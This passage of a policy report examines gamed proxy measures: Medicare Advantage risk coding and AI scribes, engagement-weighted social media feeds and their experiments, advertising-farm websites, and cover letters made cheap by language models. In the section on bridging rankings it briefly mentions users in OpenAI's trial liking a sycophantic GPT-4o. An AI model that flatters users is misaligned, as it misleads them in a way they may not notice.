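| 2026 (projected) | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

The improvement in 2024 is based on actual scores. The figures for later years are projections that assume V28 will keep lowering scores by the same amount at each step, and they do not explicitly account for insurers learning to exploit the new model. Such projections can be very inaccurate. A year earlier, MedPAC had expected scores in 2025 to be 16 percent too high before the cut.

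CMS staff applied V28 to data from 2022 and found a lower excess, only 1.5 to 2 percent after the cut. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) uses this result to question the commission's methods. But *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) points out that the staff's calculation assumes insurers would have coded in exactly the same way under the new model. KFF adds that coding intensity has tended to grow every year, so an excess of 2 percent in 2022 is consistent with 4 percent in 2026.

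Past experience suggests that some of the improvement will wear off. The 5.9 percent cut reached its full size in 2018. Correa and Patil note in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that the excess was only about 4 percent in 2018 and 2019, then rose to about 10 percent by 2022 as insurers got better at finding diagnoses. Companies already sell AI tools and training for V28. But Marr and colleagues found that scores fell in 2024 at some of the insurers with the most to lose, so those insurers had not adapted immediately.

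In the first two years of the change, insurers passed on to members only 17 to 24 percent of the expected loss from lower payments, through smaller benefits or higher charges, according to an analysis that KFF cites. Insurers had warned that the lower payments would hurt members.

### The 2027 rule on chart reviews

V28 changed the value of diagnoses but still let insurers add them through chart reviews. In April 2026 CMS decided to limit this practice in part. From 2027 it will ignore diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, which insurers submit without connecting them to a particular encounter with a doctor or hospital. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) makes an exception for people who switch insurers, and estimates that the rule will reduce payments by 1.53 percent, compared with 1.78 percent without the exception.

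The rule doesn't affect most chart reviews. In KFF's data for 2022, unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses added through chart reviews, and V28 has since stopped paying for many of those. Insurers could also work harder to link a diagnosis to a visit, which would make it count again. CMS expects underlying coding trends to raise risk scores by 2.50 percent in 2027, more than the rule takes away. To give insurers time to adjust to V28, CMS also dropped a plan to re-estimate the model's weights from more recent spending.

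The No UPCODE Act, a Senate bill, would also exclude linked chart reviews and health risk assessments. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would save $124 billion over ten years, Patil and Graham report in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*. The exclusions would remove some real illnesses from the scores. MedPAC would offset this by using two years of diagnoses instead of one, which would catch chronic conditions that doctors do not record every year. It would then apply a further cut for any remaining gap, perhaps a larger one for insurers that code more heavily.

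### AI note-taking and the price of a visit

Insurers and their contractors already use AI to search medical charts. Doctors increasingly use ambient AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the clinical notes. Independent evaluations have found that scribes reduce burnout and mental workload. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in *Policy brief* that scribes can also increase revenue, in ways that depend on the payment system. In traditional Medicare and much employer insurance, a doctor bills each visit at one of several levels, and a more detailed note can justify a higher level. In Medicare Advantage, extra diagnoses raise the insurer's payment, and the doctor benefits only if the insurer shares the gain.

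Most of the evidence concerns visit billing rather than Medicare Advantage risk scores. One exception is from Riverside Health in Virginia, where doctors using a scribe recorded 14 percent more diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores, according to the scribe's vendor. The figure probably overstates any effect on the scores, because a condition counts only once a year however often doctors record it.

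The most informative study of billing, from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It examined 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe, and compared the change in adopters' billing with the change among physicians who had not adopted one. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price physicians' work) a week. UCSF puts the increase at 5.8 percent, or about $3,044 a year per physician.

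Much of the increase probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week and billed only 0.04 more units per visit. A physician would need about 45 visits a week for the extra billing per visit to explain the 1.81-unit increase, but the study's totals imply only about ten. Insurers did not refuse a larger share of claims. However, the physicians chose whether to use a scribe, all worked for one health system, and the billing data cannot show whether the higher charges were accurate.

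### Insurers' complaints and hospitals' reply

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of health insurers, and its data partner published an analysis of tens of thousands of maternity admissions. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss had risen sharply at some hospitals, although many of the patients received no transfusion or other suitable treatment. However, a patient can have real anaemia without needing a transfusion. The analysts put the extra cost of the diagnoses at $22 million over 2023 and 2024, and linked about $2.3 billion of spending across all care to more aggressive coding with AI. Their main evidence for AI's role is that hospitals were adopting AI tools at the same time.

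A study by Trilliant Health, a market research company, found that visits at six large health systems shifted towards the highest billing levels between 2018 and 2024. All six had announced that they used AI scribes. However, the billing rules for office visits also changed in those years, and it is hard to tell how much the software contributed without a comparison to similar systems that had no scribes. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, thinks doctors had probably been billing too little before.

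DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) covers a survey by the accounting firm PwC of actuaries at 27 health plans. Nearly 70 percent placed AI documentation and coding tools among their top three causes of rising costs. These are the opinions of people whose employers pay the bills, and PwC ranked causes by how much they departed from past trends. PwC said that labour, supplies and greater use of care still added more to costs than the AI tools did.

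The American Hospital Association replies that the notes have become more accurate and that patients are sicker. It cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of the severity of hospital cases. But the index depends partly on the diagnoses hospitals record, so better or more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The ageing population is better evidence that patients are sicker, but ageing is too gradual to explain a sudden jump at particular hospitals.

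The AHA has a stronger complaint about how some insurers have responded. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically paid many high-level visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the original bill. The AHA says insurers often make such reductions without reading the notes, which would penalise accurate bills along with inflated ones. It also points out that some of the same insurers describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it. An insurer gains from more diagnoses in Medicare Advantage and loses from higher bills for visits, so its view of thorough documentation may depend on who receives the money.

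### Data that could separate accuracy from inflation

Recordings of appointments could settle part of the dispute. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Clinicians with no stake in the bill could assign a billing level and diagnoses from the recording, much as independent engineers re-measured factory emissions in Gujarat. If they agreed more often with notes written with a scribe than with notes written without one, the earlier bills had been too low. Researchers would also need to assign scribes to physicians at random, because physicians who volunteer may already differ in how they work and bill.

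A recording cannot show whether a condition mentioned in conversation was real or needed treatment. Blood tests could show whether the maternity patients had anaemia, and prescriptions and follow-up visits could show whether a new diagnosis changed anyone's care. For Medicare Advantage, the most useful test would compare the spending that the added diagnoses predict with what is later spent on those patients. Even if the diagnoses proved accurate, CMS would need to re-estimate the weights, because it set them using traditional Medicare records that omit many conditions.

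## Social media feeds and advertising sold by engagement

Social media companies let people use their services for free and charge advertisers to reach them. Facebook's revenue was $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertising, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2022 price of a thousand ad views at $6.72 on Facebook in the United States and $1.74 on Twitter. At the Facebook price, a user who sees 20 ads a day brings in about $49 a year, and one who stays long enough to see 40 brings in twice that.

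A feed is the stream of posts and ads that a user scrolls through. Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day and each read a few hundred, so a program has to choose which posts to show. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review article, points out that a general aim such as keeping people entertained doesn't help in choosing the next post. Platforms therefore use engagement as a proxy for what people value. Engagement is what users do with content, including clicks, replies, shares and time spent, and platforms can measure it for every post within seconds.

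### How a feed scores a post

For each post it might show, the program estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Twitter's program predicted ten kinds in April 2023. It then adds up the probabilities, giving each action a weight:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of an action and wᵢ is its weight. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed.

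Under new weights that Facebook chose in 2018, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. A CNN report carried by KVIA described a significant comment as one with at least five or so different words. The table applies these weights to two invented posts, using the number of actions expected from every 100 people who see each post.

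| | Friend's holiday photo | Insulting political post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 12 | 4 |
| Emoji reactions (5 points) | 3 | 4 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Score if only likes count | 12 | 4 |
| Score with the 2018 weights | 42 | 114 |

The photo gets three times as many likes, but the insult scores higher because a few people argue in the comments. Facebook also multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The photo would need a multiplier 2.7 times as large as the insult's to match its score. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook had cut emoji reactions to between zero and two points by September 2020. The insult would still lead under those values, by 94 to 27 with reactions at zero, because comments supply most of its score.

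The weights came from experiments in which some people's posts received extra likes and other people's received extra comments. Facebook used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. A comment seems to have counted 30 times as much as a like because it encouraged people to keep posting, whether or not anyone enjoyed the conversation.

### What followed at Facebook

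Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice for users' benefit. Research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, so the company would promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, even though it expected time spent to fall. Internal documents show that the company was also responding to a decline in likes, comments and reshares throughout 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook.

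By the company's own measures, the change worked. Time spent fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, users considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

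Publishers and politicians adapted to the new scores. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all" white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 percent negative.

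These witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but does not address whether the new weights made posts angrier. Facebook's own data scientists provided more persuasive evidence when they reached a similar conclusion. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, which the new system promoted.

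The data scientists proposed reducing the extra credit the program gave a post when people further down a chain of reshares were predicted to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When staff asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was open to testing but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo by the manager who briefed him. Facebook had introduced the measure to improve users' well-being, but now a reform meant to help users could go ahead only if it did not materially reduce the measure. Goodhart had noticed the same attachment to a measure among central banks that wanted to show they had met their targets. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted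 comments and shares on political posts.

### How sessions can lengthen while users lose

A platform could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a user with two sets of preferences, like someone at a party who keeps eating crisps while wishing the host would take the bowl away. The user has an impulsive side that reacts only to the post on the screen, and a reflective side whose judgement counts as what the user really wants.

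Each post is worth v on average to the reflective part while its interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, there is a probability q that the user still has some use for another. Once that interest ends, the user would like to leave, but each post has a probability p of being tempting enough to pull the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected length of a session, in posts, is

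1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and its expected net value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers the posts that follow. If the value is negative, the user stays away. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten posts on average and gains one unit from each.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Net value to user |
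|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

As a platform raises p step by step, sessions double in length, and then the user abruptly deletes the app. The user gains nothing from the longest sessions. Better content can lengthen sessions too. With p at zero and q at 0.95, the user also reads 20 posts, but gains 20 units. The platform would record the same session length in both cases, so it cannot determine which change it has made by comparing session lengths.

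If moreish posts are also somewhat more valuable, the user can gain from a moderate increase in p but lose from a large one. For example, if v = 1.5 + 0.4p and the other numbers stay the same, the value of a session rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero near p = 0.9, while sessions keep getting longer. The curve resembles the one that Gao and colleagues measured when they optimised language models against a reward model. To find the peak, a platform needs evidence other than engagement, such as surveys.

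The model treats the preferences of the user's reflective side as what the user really wants, which is a philosophical choice as much as a psychological one. It also assumes that people know how much a typical visit will be worth to them and stay away if it is worth nothing. People who misjudge this could keep visiting even though every visit leaves them worse off.

### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

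Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, and published the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and, as a chronological feed for comparison, the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

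The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Among political tweets, 62 percent of the algorithm's selection expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selection also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so for political content, higher engagement went with lower stated preference.

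Platforms could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets that each user had rated highest out of roughly 20. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. Each user's pool of tweets was small, and half of it had already been chosen for engagement, so a real platform might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

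*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey about users' broader values instead of individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X completed a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and the researchers checked which of these posts the "For You" feed promoted. On average, each user's ranking of the values correlated at 0.30 with how often those values appeared in posts from followed accounts, but at −0.15 with how strongly the feed promoted those values. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm slightly favoured the posts that did not.

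Replies may explain why the promoted posts did not match users' values. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement in the study, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, a 2 percent chance of an angry reply counts as much as a 54 percent chance of a like. The mismatch between values and promoted posts was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a second sample Republicans' values matched the promoted posts slightly.

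Epstein and colleagues present the role of replies as a hypothesis. Their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and all the correlations are modest. People's values also differ from what they want to read. Someone who cares about the environment may want to see a post attacking environmental rules, and may welcome the chance to answer it.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a feed that users control by setting weights on the values they want to see. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from the engagement feed. Epstein acknowledges in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes. The same danger appeared in the Twitter simulation.

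### What happens when toxic posts disappear

If hostile posts hold people's attention, removing them should cost the platform money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed an extension on their desktop browsers. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks in the feeds of a randomly chosen group, without notifying them. It hid text if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would consider it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7 percent of what these users would have seen and cut the average toxicity of what they did see by 73 percent.

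Users in that group spent 9 percent less time on Facebook, a drop of 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27 percent fewer ads there. On Twitter they saw 6 percent fewer ads. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts and comments became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter. A platform that hides toxic content may therefore lose some business to competitors, while part of the benefit goes to people who read its users' less toxic posts elsewhere.

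Users can spend less time on a site without being worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, although they received no extra pay for doing so. The survey also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. There was only suggestive evidence that they wanted more for hateful posts, and profanity made no clear difference. Many found the profane post more entertaining than a clean version. Toxicity scores do not distinguish hateful posts from profane ones, so a platform that hides everything above a threshold would remove some posts that people enjoy.

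*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, found that hiding toxic posts can harm the people it is meant to protect. For six weeks, an extension hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. The users who lost toxic posts also became lonelier. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people and fewer from celebrities and institutions, perhaps because even a friend's unpleasant, angry post tells the reader what the friend cares about.

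The experiment had 664 participants, so the size of this effect is uncertain, and other researchers should replicate the experiment before platforms act on it. The finding still weakens a simple reading of the earlier results, that time spent on hostile posts is wasted. Some of that engagement may have reflected a real wish to keep up with other people, even when they were behaving badly.

### The 2020 election experiments

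Many critics also blame engagement ranking for political polarisation. Academics working with Meta ran the largest tests of this idea on its platforms Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They measured affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. They spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so the algorithm had apparently been filtering out some untrustworthy content. The change had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

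Another experiment studied "echo chambers", where people hear mainly from those who agree with them. In Nyhan and colleagues' *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures, including polarisation and belief in false claims. A third experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had identified as a problem, and also found no effect on polarisation.

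These results are strong evidence against the claim that a platform could quickly calm American politics by switching off its algorithm or showing people a wider mix of sources. They do not rule out slower effects, because most participants had used algorithmic feeds for years by 2020 and the experiments changed what they saw for at most three months. The experiments also could not measure how the algorithm affects what people post. A Polish party that writes attacks because the algorithm promotes them will publish the same attacks to the few users with a chronological feed.

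Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether turning an algorithm on has a different effect from turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. For these users, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on opinions.

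The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was turned off. This is a good reason not to treat the null results from Meta's platforms as proof that feeds have no political influence. But polarisation on X did not change significantly in either direction, so the experiment's result on that question matches the earlier ones.

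### Ranking for approval across political divides

A chronological feed is a crude alternative because it orders posts by time, regardless of quality. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve of one post, while half of each party approves of another. In an audience split evenly between the parties, both posts have 50 percent approval. A simple bridging rule could multiply the two parties' approval rates, which would give the first post a score of 0.09 and the second 0.25.

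The largest test so far is in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026). They selected three new ranking methods through a competition, added two of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants used the platforms on desktop computers. For up to six months, a browser extension changed the feeds of five treatment groups of about 1,300 to 1,450 people each, while the remaining participants kept the platforms' own rankings.

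| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered posts with insults or moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
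| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop equals roughly two and a half years of growth. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

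The effect on polarisation is small enough that the Meta experiments could have missed it, so the two sets of results may not conflict. The effect could also be due to chance. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. Even if none of the five rankings had any effect, there would be about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level, assuming the outcomes were independent. All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but they share one control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments. An earlier experiment, Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), is better evidence that the effect is real. It moved hostile political posts on X for ten days, and by Stray and colleagues' account, moving them down narrowed the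 gap in feelings by 2.1 points.

The effect on the platforms' business was mixed. People spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, a net loss of 0.25 minutes. The gain on X suggests that an engagement-based feed may not even maximise time spent, so a platform might be able to improve on it without losing money. The researchers do not know why X differed. The Facebook results are consistent with the toxic-posts experiment, in which a less toxic feed held somewhat less of users' attention.

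Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news can be depressing or because the added posts displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The ranking that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones did not significantly worsen users' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

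People may also enjoy a feed that misleads them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics before and after reading three short posts. Posts chosen because the reader's own political side approved of them left people more polarised and less accurate than any other selection did. Yet readers rated these posts as more insightful, much as users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o. Bridging increased agreement in some cases, and a ranking designed to improve collective accuracy did improve it. Reading three posts in a survey is very different from using a real feed, but the experiment shows why users' approval alone is a poor test of a ranking.

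Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because it would reach phones as well as desktops and reward politicians and journalists for more constructive posts. They would also learn what the new ranking rewards. Two of the five rankings scored the wording of a post for qualities like compassion and reasoning, and a campaign could surely learn to phrase an attack in compassionate terms. Nobody had reason to do this during the experiment, because the ranking affected only a few thousand readers. A live version may test this better. According to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, members of the team are building one for users of Bluesky, a smaller network.

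### Websites made for advertising

Advertisers also rely on proxies. Outside social media, they buy much of their ad space through automated auctions, and a single campaign can appear on tens of thousands of websites that nobody at the company has looked at. Buyers judge the results by the price per thousand views and the share of ads that appeared on a screen. Some publishers build websites, known in the industry as "made for advertising" sites, purely to do well on these measures. They buy cheap traffic, often through sensational links on other sites, and surround thin articles or slideshows with ads that reload every few seconds.

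In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, which represents large American advertisers, examined $123 million of ad spending by 21 companies. Made-for-advertising sites took 15 percent of the money and 21 percent of the ad views. These figures imply that a view on such a site cost about a third less than one elsewhere, so a buyer who looked only at price would have considered it a bargain. The sites also did well on the share of ads visible on screen, because their operators had designed the pages for it.

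After the study, advertising agencies and auction companies began to exclude sites on lists of known offenders. The association's 2024 study found that the sites received 6.2 percent of spending on average and 1.1 percent for the median advertiser, so a few companies were still spending heavily on them. The timing suggests that exclusion helped, but the studies had no comparison group, and the participating advertisers were volunteers who had reason to pay attention to the problem. Publishers can also evade an exclusion list by opening a new site or showing fewer ads when an inspector visits. Buying only from a list of approved sites is harder to evade, though it can shut out legitimate small publishers.

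### Courts and regulators

Section 230, a 1996 provision of American law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Courts disagree on whether it also protects the way platforms rank posts. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous challenge that its algorithm had recommended to her daughter, reasoning that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In February 2025 another federal appeals court, in Richmond, rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised a mass murderer, and treated ranking as part of publishing.

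Other plaintiffs have avoided the question of content by suing over design. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. The features at issue included endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these features make a user who wants to stop more likely to continue to the next post. The award is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

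Some states regulate feeds directly. A 2024 California law restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand while the industry's challenge continued.

Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and to assess the risks that their ranking systems pose to society. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing its endless scroll, automatic play, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. If the Commission confirms this finding, it could fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue.

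A right to an alternative feed may achieve little by itself. Three-quarters of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, although the chronological feed was available in another tab. In the Meta experiment, moving to a chronological feed exposed people to more untrustworthy content. A researcher from the toxic-posts experiment proposes in ProMarket that regulators monitor which measures a feed optimises and check how well those measures match users' long-term welfare. Regulators would need data that only the platforms hold and a measure of welfare that the platforms do not control.

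## Job applications, research papers and music after AI made them cheap

The operators of made-for-advertising sites needed people to write their thin articles until language models made text almost free. This also causes trouble for institutions that used the effort of writing as a proxy for something else. An employer with 60 applicants for a small job can't test them all, and employers have long taken a cover letter that responds closely to the advert as a sign of ability. It can also be a sign of interest in the job, an economist notes in Knowledge at Wharton's *ai is killing the cover letter*, since few people will spend an hour writing to an employer they don't care about. An applicant with a language model can now produce such a letter in seconds.

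### How a costly signal sorts people

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an activity can reveal people's ability even if it doesn't improve their work. His example was education, but the argument also applies to cover letters. Suppose an able person's work is worth $200 to employers and a less able person's is worth $100. Employers can't observe ability, and competition makes them pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a tailored letter takes an able applicant $40 worth of time and a less able one $120 worth.

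Suppose a tailored letter costs an able applicant $40 to write and a less able applicant $120. If employers pay $200 to people who send one and $100 to everyone else, only able applicants write, because the letter gains them $100. Now suppose a language model writes the letter for $1. Everyone sends one, and if a quarter of applicants are able, employers offer everyone the average value of $125.

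| Applicant | Pay minus writing cost, before | Pay minus writing cost, after |
|---|---|---|
| Able | $160 | $124 |
| Less able | $100 | $124 |

Employers could use cover letters to sort applicants because writing one took less able applicants more effort. If a tool had only halved everyone's effort, employers could have asked for letters twice as long. Once writing takes almost no effort for anyone, letters of any length no longer separate more able applicants from less able ones.

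In this simple version, society even gains from the tool. Among 100 applicants, the 25 able ones save $1,000 of writing time, and the whole group spends $100 on the tool. The missing information does harm when it matters who gets which job, such as when an employer has to choose one person from dozens.

A proxy can fail this way without anyone gaming it. Volkswagen's engineers set out to beat a test, but an applicant may use a language model just to save an hour, and every sentence in the letter may be true. Employers still lose the evidence such letters gave them, because people who would not have written one before now send one too, so rules against dishonesty cannot restore it.

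### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this account on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short online jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application has a price and a short written proposal. Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, applicants took about a minute and a half on average to read the advert and write to the employer, so the signal never took much effort to produce.

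Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job by having a language model give it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. These counted double, but scored zero if the proposal was nearly identical to another by the same person. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

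They then estimated how much an applicant would have had to lower their price to gain the same appeal as a better proposal gave them. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months from late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |

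Before ChatGPT, a higher score also predicted that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards it didn't. The time an applicant had spent on a proposal still predicted success, but employers can't see that. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the ones that took less time scored higher. An employer who chose the best-tailored of these would tend to pick someone who had put in less effort.

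Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modeling the market before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired people in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and people in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. The combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because applicants no longer spent time on proposals and employers paid less for weaker workers.

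The real change was probably smaller than the simulated one, since employers in 2024 still put some value on a good proposal. The result also depends on abler workers asking for higher prices, as they tended to in this market. Employers who can't judge ability rely more on price, which here favours less able workers because they tend to ask for less. Reputation is a poor substitute for proposals in judging ability. In the model, reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, and relying on reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

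*Labor market signals* (2026), a later study from Tilburg University based on two field experiments, finds that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not win them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. As in Galdin and Silbert's study, the letters became less informative, but weaker applicants gained less than they did there.

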